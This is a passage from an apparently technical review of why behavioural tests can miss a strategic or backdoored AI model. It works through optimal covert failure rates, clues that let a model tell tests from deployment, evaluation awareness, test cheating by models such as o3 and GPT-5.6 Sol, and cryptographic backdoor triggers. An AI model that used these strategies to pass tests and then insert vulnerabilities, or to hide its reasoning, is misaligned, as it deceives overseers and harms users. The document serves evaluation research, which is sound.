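Always starting with B doesn't solve the problem, because another model might react badly to B and well to A. Any overseer strategy starts with one of the two methods at least half the time, and some model reacts badly to that method and well to the other. Switching methods later doesn't help, because the damage is permanent. Against that model, the strategy's policy regret is therefore at least $(T-1)/2$. Arora and colleagues conclude that no strategy can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than $T$ against every adaptive opponent.

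A learner can even achieve low ordinary regret by making the alternatives look bad. If some action always provokes the opponent into giving every choice the maximum loss for a round, repeating that action keeps regret low. Training that made a model fail under every method would therefore score as well on this measure as training that worked.

The opponent can also cause lasting losses without permanently punishing the learner for a past choice. EXP3, a standard algorithm for choosing between options when the learner sees only the result of its own choice, keeps a probability for each option. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent that calculates these probabilities and sets each option's loss equal to its probability. The algorithm moves towards choosing all options equally often and keeps losing at a constant rate, whereas repeating any single option would make the average loss shrink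 to zero.

### When the opponent forgets

Policy regret becomes manageable if the opponent's memory is limited. Arora and colleagues call an opponent $m$-memory-bounded if the loss in each round depends only on the player's current action and the previous $m$ actions. The player can then run an ordinary algorithm, repeat each action it chooses for a batch of $\tau > m$ rounds, and give the algorithm only the average loss after each batch. From round $m+1$ of a batch onward, the loss depends only on the repeated action, so it is exactly what the player would have incurred by choosing that action all along.

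If the original algorithm has ordinary regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the batched version has policy regret of at most

$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau .$$

The first term is the algorithm's regret, multiplied by $\tau$ because each choice lasts $\tau$ rounds. The second covers the first $m$ rounds of each batch, when the opponent may still be reacting to the previous choice, and the third covers an incomplete batch at the end. If the algorithm's regret grows as $\sqrt J$, the right batch length makes policy regret grow as $T^{2/3}$.

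With two options and a million rounds, the EXP3 bound that Arora and colleagues use limits ordinary regret to about 3,100, or 0.3 percentage points of the average. If the model remembers ten rounds, using batches of 345 rounds limits policy regret to at most about 87,000, or 8.7 points. An overseer can therefore learn how a model with limited memory responds to each option, but with a much weaker guarantee. The guarantee also covers only comparisons with choosing the same option every round. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) shows that for a broader set of alternatives, efficient learning can be impossible even when the opponent's memory is bounded and its losses have additional structure.

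Christiano's definition of $\rho$ handles the same problem differently, by including the later consequences of each decision in its score. The scores therefore add up to the true difference from an aligned model, including how everyone would have reacted. In the example with methods A and B, the first choice alone can cause 999 failures, so $\rho$ is almost as large as the total at stake and the setting isn't low-stakes. If the opponent forgets after $m$ rounds, one choice can affect only $m+1$ rounds, so $\rho$ is at most $m+1$. This definition is hard to apply in practice because an overseer would have to judge a decision's long-run effects when scoring it, and may not see them for years.

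Bounded memory is a plausible assumption for a model with frozen weights whose notes the overseer regularly deletes. It is harder to defend when the overseer keeps retraining the model, because the effects of an early update to the weights can last indefinitely. Resetting the datacentre, as Buhl and colleagues propose, deletes the agent's files but does not undo earlier training.

### The response gap

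Low regret can also occur because an opponent has not yet used its most harmful strategy. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team of agents in which an attacker secretly controls some members, for example through prompt injection. The team announces a plan, and the compromised agents may replace their parts of it. The learner sees the plan and the outcome, but not what the agents actually did.

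In episode $k$, let $m_k$ be the team's expected reward against the attack that the attacker actually used, and let $W(\pi_k)$ be what its policy $\pi_k$ would earn against the worst possible attack. Let $v^*$ be the highest reward that any policy can guarantee. Adding and subtracting $m_k$ gives, over $K$ episodes,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(v^*-W(\pi_k)\bigr) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(v^*-m_k\bigr) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(m_k-W(\pi_k)\bigr).$$

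The left-hand side is the security regret, which measures how vulnerable the team's policies were. The first sum on the right is the return regret, which depends only on the attacks that took place. The second sum is the response gap, the extra harm that the attacker could have done but did not.

A small example shows that the learner cannot estimate this gap from outcomes. The learner chooses between two procedures for work that a compromised colleague can sabotage. One procedure is immune to sabotage, but the learner doesn't know which. If the colleague never attempts sabotage, every episode succeeds under both procedures, so the return regret is zero and the record is the same whichever procedure is immune. Each choice the learner makes is vulnerable in one of the two possible worlds, so over $K$ episodes the security regrets in the two worlds add up to $K$. After 1,000 successful episodes,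 the expected security regret is at least 500 in one of them.

Sun and Wang give an algorithm whose expected return regret grows roughly with $\sqrt K$ whatever the attacker does, assuming that the learner can solve a difficult planning problem almost exactly in each episode. Its average return regret therefore shrinks towards zero, but its security regret still includes the whole response gap. If every attack came within 0.01 of the worst possible reward, the gap would be at most 0.01 per episode. The learner cannot check this from the plans and outcomes alone, and an attacker that wanted to hide a weakness would have good reason to avoid its strongest attacks.

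## Tests a model can and cannot tell from real use

A strategic model can leave a clean record by behaving well until its developer releases it, just as an attacker does by saving its strongest attacks for later. Kovařík and colleagues use a simple game to work out how far testing can limit such a model, and find that the answer depends mostly on whether the model can tell tests from real use.

### The evaluation game

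A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests. If the assistant passes them all, the company releases it to handle 10,000 real tasks. A failure is a security vulnerability in the code, and for now we assume the company spots every one in the tests. The company puts the chance that the assistant is misaligned at 50%. A misaligned assistant gains from inserting vulnerabilities into real code, and the tests affect that gain only because failing one prevents its release.

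The earlier calculation, in which passing 1,000 tests almost ruled out misalignment, depends heavily on the assumption that a misaligned assistant fails each task with a fixed probability of 1%. If the rate were 0.1%, a misaligned assistant would have a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and a pass on every test would lower the probability of misalignment only from 50% to 27%. A strategic assistant can choose a lower failure rate to make passing more likely.

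If the assistant can always tell tests from real use, it can pass all 1,000 tests and then insert a vulnerability in every one of the 10,000 real tasks. A clean test record is then no evidence of alignment. Passing a hard test still shows that the assistant has the skill to pass it, but failing one doesn't show that it lacks the skill, because it may have failed on purpose.

### When the model never knows where it is

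Suppose instead that tests and real tasks look exactly alike and that the assistant remembers nothing from one task to the next. It then cannot wait until after the release to misbehave. It can only choose one probability $p$ of inserting a vulnerability and apply it to every task.

Let the assistant's payoff be 0 if the company doesn't release it, 1 for each real task in which it inserts a vulnerability, and $u$ for each real task in which it writes secure code, where $u$ is less than 1. Its expected payoff is the chance of passing every test times the payoff after release:

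$$V(p) = (1-p)^{1000}\times 10{,}000\,\bigl[p+(1-p)\,u\bigr].$$

In the simplest case, $u = 0$, so the assistant gains nothing from a release unless it misbehaves. It then maximises $p(1-p)^{1000}$. The derivative is $(1-p)^{999}\,(1 - p - 1000p)$, which is zero at $p = 1/1001$, or about 0.1%. The chance of passing is $(1000/1001)^{1000}$, or about 37%. If the company releases the assistant, the expected number of vulnerabilities is 10,000/1,001, or about 10.

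This agrees with the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of 0.3% after 1,000 clean tests. At that rate, the assistant would insert about 30 vulnerabilities after release, but it would have a 5% chance of passing all the tests and being released. If we count a blocked release as zero vulnerabilities, the expected number is 1.5 at a rate of 0.3% and 3.7 at a rate of 0.1%.

No rate of misbehavior gives expected damage above 3.7, so this limit holds for any assistant that can't tell tests from real tasks, whatever its goals. The limit shrinks as the company adds tests. With $N$ tests the most damaging rate is $1/(N+1)$, so ten times as many tests reduce the expected damage by a factor of about ten. An assistant that uses the most damaging rate still has about a 37% chance of passing, because it misbehaves less as tests are added.

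The best rate for the assistant falls quickly if it also gains a little from secure code in real use. Starting from perfect behaviour, a small rate $p$ adds $p(1-u)$ to the payoff from each real task. But it also creates a chance of about $1000p$ of failing a test and losing the $u$ that each task would have earned. The gain is larger than the loss only if $u$ is below 1/1001. In general, the best rate is

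$$p^* = \frac{1-1001u}{1001\,(1-u)},$$

or zero if this is negative. At $u = 0.0005$ it is 0.05%, and at $u = 0.001$ it is zero. An assistant that values a secure real task at a thousandth of a vulnerable one would therefore never misbehave. If it slightly dislikes writing secure code, with $u = -0.001$, its best rate is 0.2% and its chance of passing falls to 14%. The company can't observe $u$, so the limit of 3.7 is safer to rely on than a guess about what the assistant wants.

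The game also assumes that every failure in a test is visible and that one failure is enough to block the release. But an aligned assistant can make mistakes too, and if it did so on 0.1% of tasks, this rule would block it 63% of the time. If a misaligned assistant can cause a kind of harm that the company never notices, it has no reason to write code that is really secure. It can cause that harm on every task, and the tests don't limit it.

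### Clues that appear in only one place

Tests and real tasks rarely look exactly alike. Kovařík and colleagues consider an assistant that usually can't tell them apart but sometimes sees a "smoking gun", a clue that appears only in tests or only in real use. For example, a task might mention a news event that happened after the company wrote its tests.

Suppose a clue appears in a share $Q$ of real tasks and never in a test. Inserting a vulnerability whenever the clue is present carries no risk, so a misaligned assistant always does so. On all other tasks it must again choose a rate $p$. With $u = 0$, its payoff is proportional to

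$$(1-p)^{1000}\,\bigl[p+(1-p)\,Q\bigr].$$

This is the earlier formula with $Q$ in place of $u$, so the best $p$ is zero once the clue appears in at least one real task in 1,001. The assistant then behaves perfectly on every test and misbehaves only when the clue appears. If one real task in 100 contains the clue, the company should expect 100 vulnerabilities, even after a million clean tests.

If the clue is rarer, appearing in one real task in 10,000, adding tests lowers $p$ until there are about 10,000 of them. After that, the assistant misbehaves only on tasks with the clue, and one expected vulnerability remains no matter how many tests the company adds.

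A clue that appears only in tests weakens them in a different way. Suppose the assistant recognises 99% of the tests and never mistakes a real task for a test. It behaves well on the tests it recognises, so only about 10 of the 1,000 can reveal bad behaviour. Its best rate on the remaining tests and on real tasks rises to about 10%, and the company should expect about 1,000 vulnerabilities after release.

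| What a misaligned assistant can tell (with $u = 0$) | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Expected vulnerabilities in 10,000 real tasks, if released |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it has a fixed failure rate of 1% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Nothing, and it picks the best rate | 37% | 10 |
| It recognises 1% of real tasks | 100% | 100 |
| It recognises 99% of tests | 37% | 999 |
| It recognises everything | 100% | 10,000 |

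### How well models recognise tests

The usual way to measure how well a model recognizes tests is to show it transcripts of conversations and ask whether each came from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine frontier models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model in that study had an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks. AUROC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5.

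Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models, 413 newer test transcripts and 333 real ones. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models in the study.

They also found that the result depends on how researchers ask. They asked each model up to five questions, chosen for that model from a list of 20. Using the same five questions for every model lowered some scores by as much as 0.08. GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of certain coding and office transcripts as tests when asked about the motivation behind the tasks, but more than 89% when asked about the origin of the same transcripts. A single figure for how often a model recognises tests can therefore hide large differences between reasonable ways of asking.

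The style of a transcript also affects how test-like it seems. Six models rated real conversations from each of the six, and all of them rated those written by Claude models the least test-like. Which model wrote the transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the ratings. A comparison between two models can therefore give different results depending on whose conversations the researchers use.

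Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, in a fresh context, as tests or real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning suggested it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users trying out the model or wanting help with school assignments.

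Li and colleagues treat such figures as an upper bound on unprompted recognition, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. But this assumes that models answer honestly. An AUROC also averages over all transcripts, whereas in the evaluation game a model needs to be sure about only one real task in 1,001, which a model with a mediocre score could still manage.

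### What models write about being tested

To find out whether a model thinks about tests without being prompted, developers usually have another model read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Remarks about being tested are fairly rare in most settings. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models made such remarks in fewer than 5% of cases in every condition. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 occasionally suspected that it was in a safety test but was rarely certain.

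The measured rate of test awareness also depends on which text the judge reads. *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear signs of test awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's raw reasoning but only 2.6% of its summarised reasoning.

A model that rarely mentions being tested may not recognise tests, or it may recognise them without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that Claude Opus 4.5 brought up being tested in 11.0% of interactions and its successor, Opus 4.6, in 2.3%. But when the institute asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Anyone who relied on spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

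To find out whether a model recognizes a test, researchers have examined its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, on six open models. At each model's best layer, the probe distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign of awareness, and such signs were hardly more common in answers to the prompts that the probe rated most test-like. The probe may also have picked up differences in subject or format, since the real prompts came from everyday chats and the test prompts from a benchmark on honesty.

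No one knows which prompts a model has really recognised as tests, so there are no true labels to check a probe against. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create such labels by training Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answers whenever it classified a prompt as a test. They fine-tuned it on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that do this. Further training taught it to stop discussing tests in its reasoning while still adding the sign.

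How often the model added the sign depended strongly on what the researchers told it. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model added the sign to 5.0% of answers by default and to 94.3% when the system prompt described the interaction as an evaluation. When the prompt said it was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every benchmark tested. Without such a hint, the model added the sign mostly when the format resembled an exam. It did so in 99.7% of answers on a multiple-choice knowledge test but in few answers on most safety tests.

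Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether three kinds of interpretability tool could predict the sign from the activations before it. The best version of each had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four benchmarks, and on one benchmark none did reliably better than chance. This is discouraging because the trained model relied on obvious cues, and a real model might not. However, the study covers only one model and one training method.

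### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters for a safety claim only if the model then behaves differently. A short calculation separates the two. Suppose the tests are otherwise just like real tasks. The model believes it is in a test on a share $r$ of the tests and a share $r'$ of the real tasks. It fails at rate $f_1$ when it believes this and at rate $f_0$ when it doesn't. Then

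$$\text{deployment failure rate} - \text{test failure rate} = (r-r')\,(f_0-f_1).$$

The first factor measures how well the model can tell tests from real use, and the second measures how much its belief about being tested changes its behaviour. If either is zero, the tests correctly measure how the model behaves in real use.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on the second factor. The researchers altered the activations of Nemotron 49B, an open model, to make it more or less inclined to treat a situation as a test. Strengthening this tendency cut the rate of self-preservation bias from 56.7% to 39.9%, while weakening it barely changed the rate. Believing that it is being tested therefore seems to improve the model's behaviour, but this belief probably didn't distort the original result, because the model had rarely held it. Only 0.8%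 of the original answers contained words about being tested. These conclusions are tentative because changing activations can affect more than the intended belief.

In 2025, OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research studied the same question in OpenAI's o3. The model sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment". According to Donnelly and colleagues, adding such reasoning to the chain of thought or removing it changed how often the model took covert actions. The wider evidence they review is mixed. One study of open reasoning models found that adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers. In another, researchers steered models towards or away from test awareness, and the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models.

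OpenAI's March 2026 follow-up post traced where o3's remarks came from. During a stage of training that rewarded only capabilities, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training included no alignment tests. o3 also remarked more often on a broader set of topics, including how a task is graded or monitored. The post calls this broader reasoning "metagaming", a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game.

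o3 did not reliably behave better when it reasoned more in this way. In many of the alignment tests, its rate of misaligned actions stayed high or rose. A model can recognise a test and still misjudge what the test rewards, for example by concluding that the right answer is always to follow instructions, even dangerous ones. In one test, o3's remarks about being evaluated increased over training when it learned that a high score on a set of questions would block its deployment, but not when a low score would.

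Training between the capabilities stage and release reduced metagaming and misaligned actions in one test but increased both in another. In a scenario where the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the scenario about scores blocking deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI and Apollo could not tell whether the decreases in the first scenario meant that the model had become better aligned or had only stopped writing its metagaming down.

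### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

A model that reasons about how a test works can also exploit it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on its standard agent setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate answers containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

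METR scored the same runs in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on how cheating is counted. Counting it as failure measures how often the model solves tasks within the rules, but underestimates the ability of a model that cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for answers that the model may only have copied. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

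METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other evidence, including benchmark results that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

METR found the openness of the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. If OpenAI's monitoring catches cheating and attempts to conceal it, it would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer problems, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

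### Tests built from real conversations

The most direct way to stop a model from recognising tests is to make them from real use. Williams and colleagues take past ChatGPT conversations, only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and remove identifying information. They then delete everything after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next reply. A grader model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

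GPT-5.2 classed 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.38% for real ones. A model that misbehaves only when it sees no sign of a test would therefore have almost the same failure rate in the simulation as in real use. On one of the conventional tests, GPT-5.2 recognised 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, so such a model could misbehave in only 1.1% of them, compared with 94.6% of real conversations. The test would understate its failure rate by a factor of about 85.

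The two percentages are close, which is good evidence that simulated conversations don't look like ordinary tests. But a model might still be able to tell them from real ones, because the researchers asked GPT-5.2 about tests in general, not about small differences between a real conversation and its reconstruction.

Unlike most tests, the simulation makes predictions that developers can check after release. Williams and colleagues checked them for several GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual sets of challenging prompts. In 13 cases, both methods covered a kind of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Most of the simulation's predicted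 rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates in real use.

The simulation did less well against a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. Many rates had hardly changed, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation was more useful when a rate changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a warning. It beat the simple forecast in 8 of 11 such cases.

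The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments. Without these, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. However, the same grader scored both the simulation and real use, so any misbehaviour it can't detect is missing from both figures.

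Software agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and servers that may have changed or that an untested model shouldn't touch. OpenAI has another model imitate the responses of these files and servers. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave a model based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had no extra information. When the imitating model had the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model might still notice differences that this one missed.

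People outside OpenAI can also use the method, though less accurately. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

The earlier replies in a simulated conversation come from an older model, while in real use after release most would come from the new model itself. A model that could recognise its own style might use this difference to detect a simulation, although users sometimes switch models during real conversations too. The difference is hard to remove from any of these tests. To see whether rewriting more of a conversation would hide its origin, Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to its last nine messages, but the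 original writer still influenced how test-like the conversation seemed.

Developers can also build tests from failures they have observed. OpenAI paused internal use of an agent designed for long tasks after incidents with it, and turned the failures into new tests. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. But the post on metagaming warns that this process can also select for unwanted behaviour. The new tests contain only misbehaviour that monitors caught, so a model that misbehaves only where it isn't monitored could do well on all of them.

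## Proofs that behavioural tests can fall short

A model that misbehaves only on inputs its testers rarely try can pass thousands of tests and still fail often in use. Srivastava calculates how far off an evaluator's estimate of such a model's deployment failure rate can be if the evaluator sees only the model's outputs. The trigger could be a sign that no one is testing the model, but the model doesn't have to be strategic. The trigger could also be abusive language, which some users write all the time and a test set may hardly contain. The paper is a single-author preprint, and some of its results are sounder than others, but its central argument is short enough to check in full.

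### Two models with one test record

Suppose the trigger appears in a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and a larger share $\delta$ of real inputs (the earlier $q$). A safe model ignores the trigger. An unsafe model's expected score is $L$ higher than the safe model's on inputs with the trigger, and the two models behave identically on all other inputs. Their deployment failure rates therefore differ by $\delta L$.

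The evaluator draws $m$ independent tests. With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, none of them contains the trigger, and the two models leave the same record. The evaluator must then give the same estimate for both, and whatever the estimate is, its errors for the two models add up to at least $\delta L$. Srivastava concludes that for at least one of the models, the expected error of any method is at least

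$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m .$$

For example, let $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $L = 1$. The trigger then appears in one in 10,000 test inputs and one in ten real inputs. The unsafe model always fails when the trigger appears and only then, so its deployment failure rate is 10%, compared with 0% for the safe model. A run of 1,000 tests has a 90.5% chance of never including the trigger, so the bound is about 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points.

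Srivastava's bound understates the error because the proof counts only whether the estimate is closer to the wrong rate than to the right one. Adding the two errors directly doubles the bound to 4.5 points. In this example, an evaluator's best option is to report about 4.75% after a clean run, which gives an expected error of about 4.75 points for either model.

This is consistent with the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the unsafe model's failure rate on the test pool, where the actual rate is 0.01%. The bound applies only to the test pool, and the trigger is 1,000 times as common in real use.

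The chance that every test misses the trigger is at most $e^{-m\varepsilon}$, so to find it with probability $1-\eta$, it is enough to run

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

tests, and when $\varepsilon$ is small, hardly fewer will do. For 95% confidence this is the rule of three in reverse, and it comes to about 30,000 tests in the example.

But the evaluator doesn't know $\varepsilon$, so even after 30,000 clean tests, a trigger that is rarer still in the pool could be common in use. Testing the model on randomly chosen real inputs instead takes far fewer tests. The trigger is then as common in the tests as in use, and 29 tests are enough to find it with 95% probability. A random audit of the released model has the same advantage, and Srivastava recommends monitoring models in use as well as testing them.

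### Evaluators who choose their inputs

An evaluator may do better by choosing each input in the light of earlier answers instead of drawing from a fixed pool. To rule this out in the worst case, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs. Each new input then contains a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$, however cleverly the evaluator picks it. The expected error is at least

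$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

This bound is far smaller, as the same example shows. The errors are in percentage points.

| Number of tests | Chance that every test misses the trigger | Bound on error with random tests | Bound on error with chosen tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 2.26 | 0.0023 |
| 5,000 | 60.7% | 1.52 | 0.0013 |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 0.92 | 0 |
| 30,000 | 5.0% | 0.12 | 0 |

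Scattering the triggers at random hides them from users as well as evaluators. On average, only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of real inputs contains a trigger, so the unsafe model's failure rate in deployment is 0.01% instead of 10%. An evaluator who mistakes it for the safe model still gets the failure rate almost right. The theorem therefore does not prevent a careful evaluator from showing that a model rarely fails, and Srivastava acknowledges that it cannot produce a large gap between failure rates in testing and deployment.

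Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a large gap. A trapdoor one-way function $f$ is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key, the trapdoor. Suppose each input consists of two 128-bit strings, $x$ and $\pi$, and the model misbehaves only if $f(\pi) = x$. An evaluator who tries random strings triggers the misbehaviour with probability $2^{-128}$ per test. Someone who holds the trapdoor can compute a matching $\pi$ for any $x$, so every input in use can contain a trigger. If such functions exist, which cryptographers generally assume but have not proved, no evaluator with realistic computing power can identify the unsafe model noticeably better than by guessing.

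The evaluator must also be unable to compute $f$. Otherwise it could produce a trigger by picking any $\pi$ and computing $x = f(\pi)$. Since the model has to compute $f$ internally, an evaluator who can study the weights may be able to extract it, so the theorem applies only to tests of outputs. The theorem also assumes that someone supplies matching strings during use. An attacker who has planted a backdoor could realistically do this, but ordinary users do not put such codes in their requests.

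A gap can also arise without cryptography if the evaluator knows too little about what users will ask. Srivastava assumes that triggers are scattered at random, independently of the inputs users send. If users mostly send a kind of request that the evaluator has no reason to try, and the model fails on that kind, choosing test inputs cleverly does not help. The evaluator can fix this by learning what users send, which is easier than breaking a code. Srivastava also points out that the proofs concern the worst possible models and do not show that ordinary training produces hidden triggers.

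### Looking inside the model

To get around this limit, Srivastava proposes a probe that reads the model's internals and classifies each input as containing the trigger or not. The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows how often the probe is right on inputs with and without the trigger, and has random samples of both test and real inputs. For a probe that is right 90% of the time, Srivastava claims that about 62,000 inputs of each kind are enough to estimate the deployment failure rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

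The proof has an error. It relies on a formula meant to correct for the probe's mistakes when estimating how often the model fails on triggered inputs. Suppose 10% of inputs contain the trigger and the model fails on exactly those inputs. The true failure rate on triggered inputs is then 100%, but for a probe that is right 90% of the time, the formula gives 56%.

The assumptions would also make the probe unnecessary in most cases. In Srivastava's framework, the model reacts only to the input, so an evaluator with a random sample of real inputs could run the model on them and score the outputs instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 scored outputs would give the same accuracy.

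A probe could still help where outputs are hard to score, because the method does correctly estimate how common the trigger is. If the 90%-accurate probe flags 18% of real inputs, the trigger is in about (0.18 − 0.10)/0.80, or 10%, of them. Assuming that the model fails on all of those gives a cautious upper estimate of the harm they cause. But this requires knowing the probe's accuracy, which can only be measured on inputs already known to contain the trigger. The attempts to detect evaluation awareness from a model's activations ran into the same difficulty.

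### Inferring a model's values from its behaviour

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks whether tests can reveal a model's values, not just how often it fails. The main theorem assumes that the tests cover finitely many situations, that a model can respond to clues about whether it is in a test, and that two sets of values lead to the same behaviour in every tested situation but not elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no behavioural test can tell which of the two sets a model has. This follows almost immediately from the last assumption, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility.

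In one illustration, agents cross a grid containing lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails beside the bridge, but only half of the layouts in deployment do. One agent always avoids the lava. Another steers by the guardrails and fails without them, and a third takes a risky shortcut when it sees too few of them. All three have the same test record, although only the first is robust and only the third changes its plan in response to the guardrails. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to comply when a prompt clearly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit. Ordinary supervised training was enough to produce this behaviour, which shows that such models can exist but not that they arise unintentionally.

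The theorem is a weaker objection to a bound on the failure rate than it seems, because an evaluator doesn't have to know a model's values if every set of values that fits the evidence gives a low failure rate. Srivastava's argument is a stronger objection because its two models have different failure rates.

Santos-Grueiro also proves a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and use. Let $I$ be the information that all the model's observations together give about which setting it is in. The probability of any behaviour then differs between the two settings by at most $\sqrt{2I}$. This makes precise the view of Kovařík and colleagues that tests are informative to the extent that a model cannot tell them from real use.

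To guarantee a difference below 1 percentage point, $I$ must be at most 0.00005 nats, whereas for a model that can always tell tests from real use, it is 0.69 nats. The formula can also greatly overstate the possible difference. If a clue appears in 1% of real tasks and never in tests, and nothing else differs, the formula allows a difference of 8 points, although the model could change its behaviour in only that 1% of tasks. In practice, the main obstacle is measuring $I$, because an evaluator who finds nothing that distinguishes tests from real use may have missed a clue that the model can detect.

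### Averages and claims about every input

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows that what finite tests can establish depends on the kind of claim. If the evaluator knows the distribution of inputs and can sample from it, tests can bound a fixed model's average failure rate without any assumption about how the model works. Bounding the failure rate in several settings at once, such as different languages, is harder. If the settings share no inputs, each needs its own tests, since a model that does well in one could do badly in another.

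When the settings overlap, the evaluator can use one shared sample and weight each score by the ratio of that input's frequency in a given setting to its frequency in the sample. The more uneven the weights are, the more tests the evaluator needs. In the example with the trigger, matching the test pool to real use would require a weight of 1,000 on inputs with the trigger and about 0.9 on the rest. The average squared weight is about 101, so the evaluator would need roughly 100 times as many tests as with a sample of real inputs. Srivastava's evaluator can't use this method, however many tests it runs, because it does not know which inputs need the larger weight. The two papers' results are therefore consistent, but they rest on different assumptions about what the evaluator knows about real use.

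Claims about every possible input are much harder to establish. Suppose a model takes 40-bit strings as inputs, about 1.1 trillion in all, and fails on 275,000 consecutive ones, starting at a random point. A million tests have at most about a 25% chance of hitting any of them, so an evaluator who sees a million passes cannot tell whether the model fails on no inputs or on 275,000. Assuming that the model is simple doesn't help, because a tiny program can check whether an input lies between two numbers. Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this for small circuits and expect similar results for neural networks.

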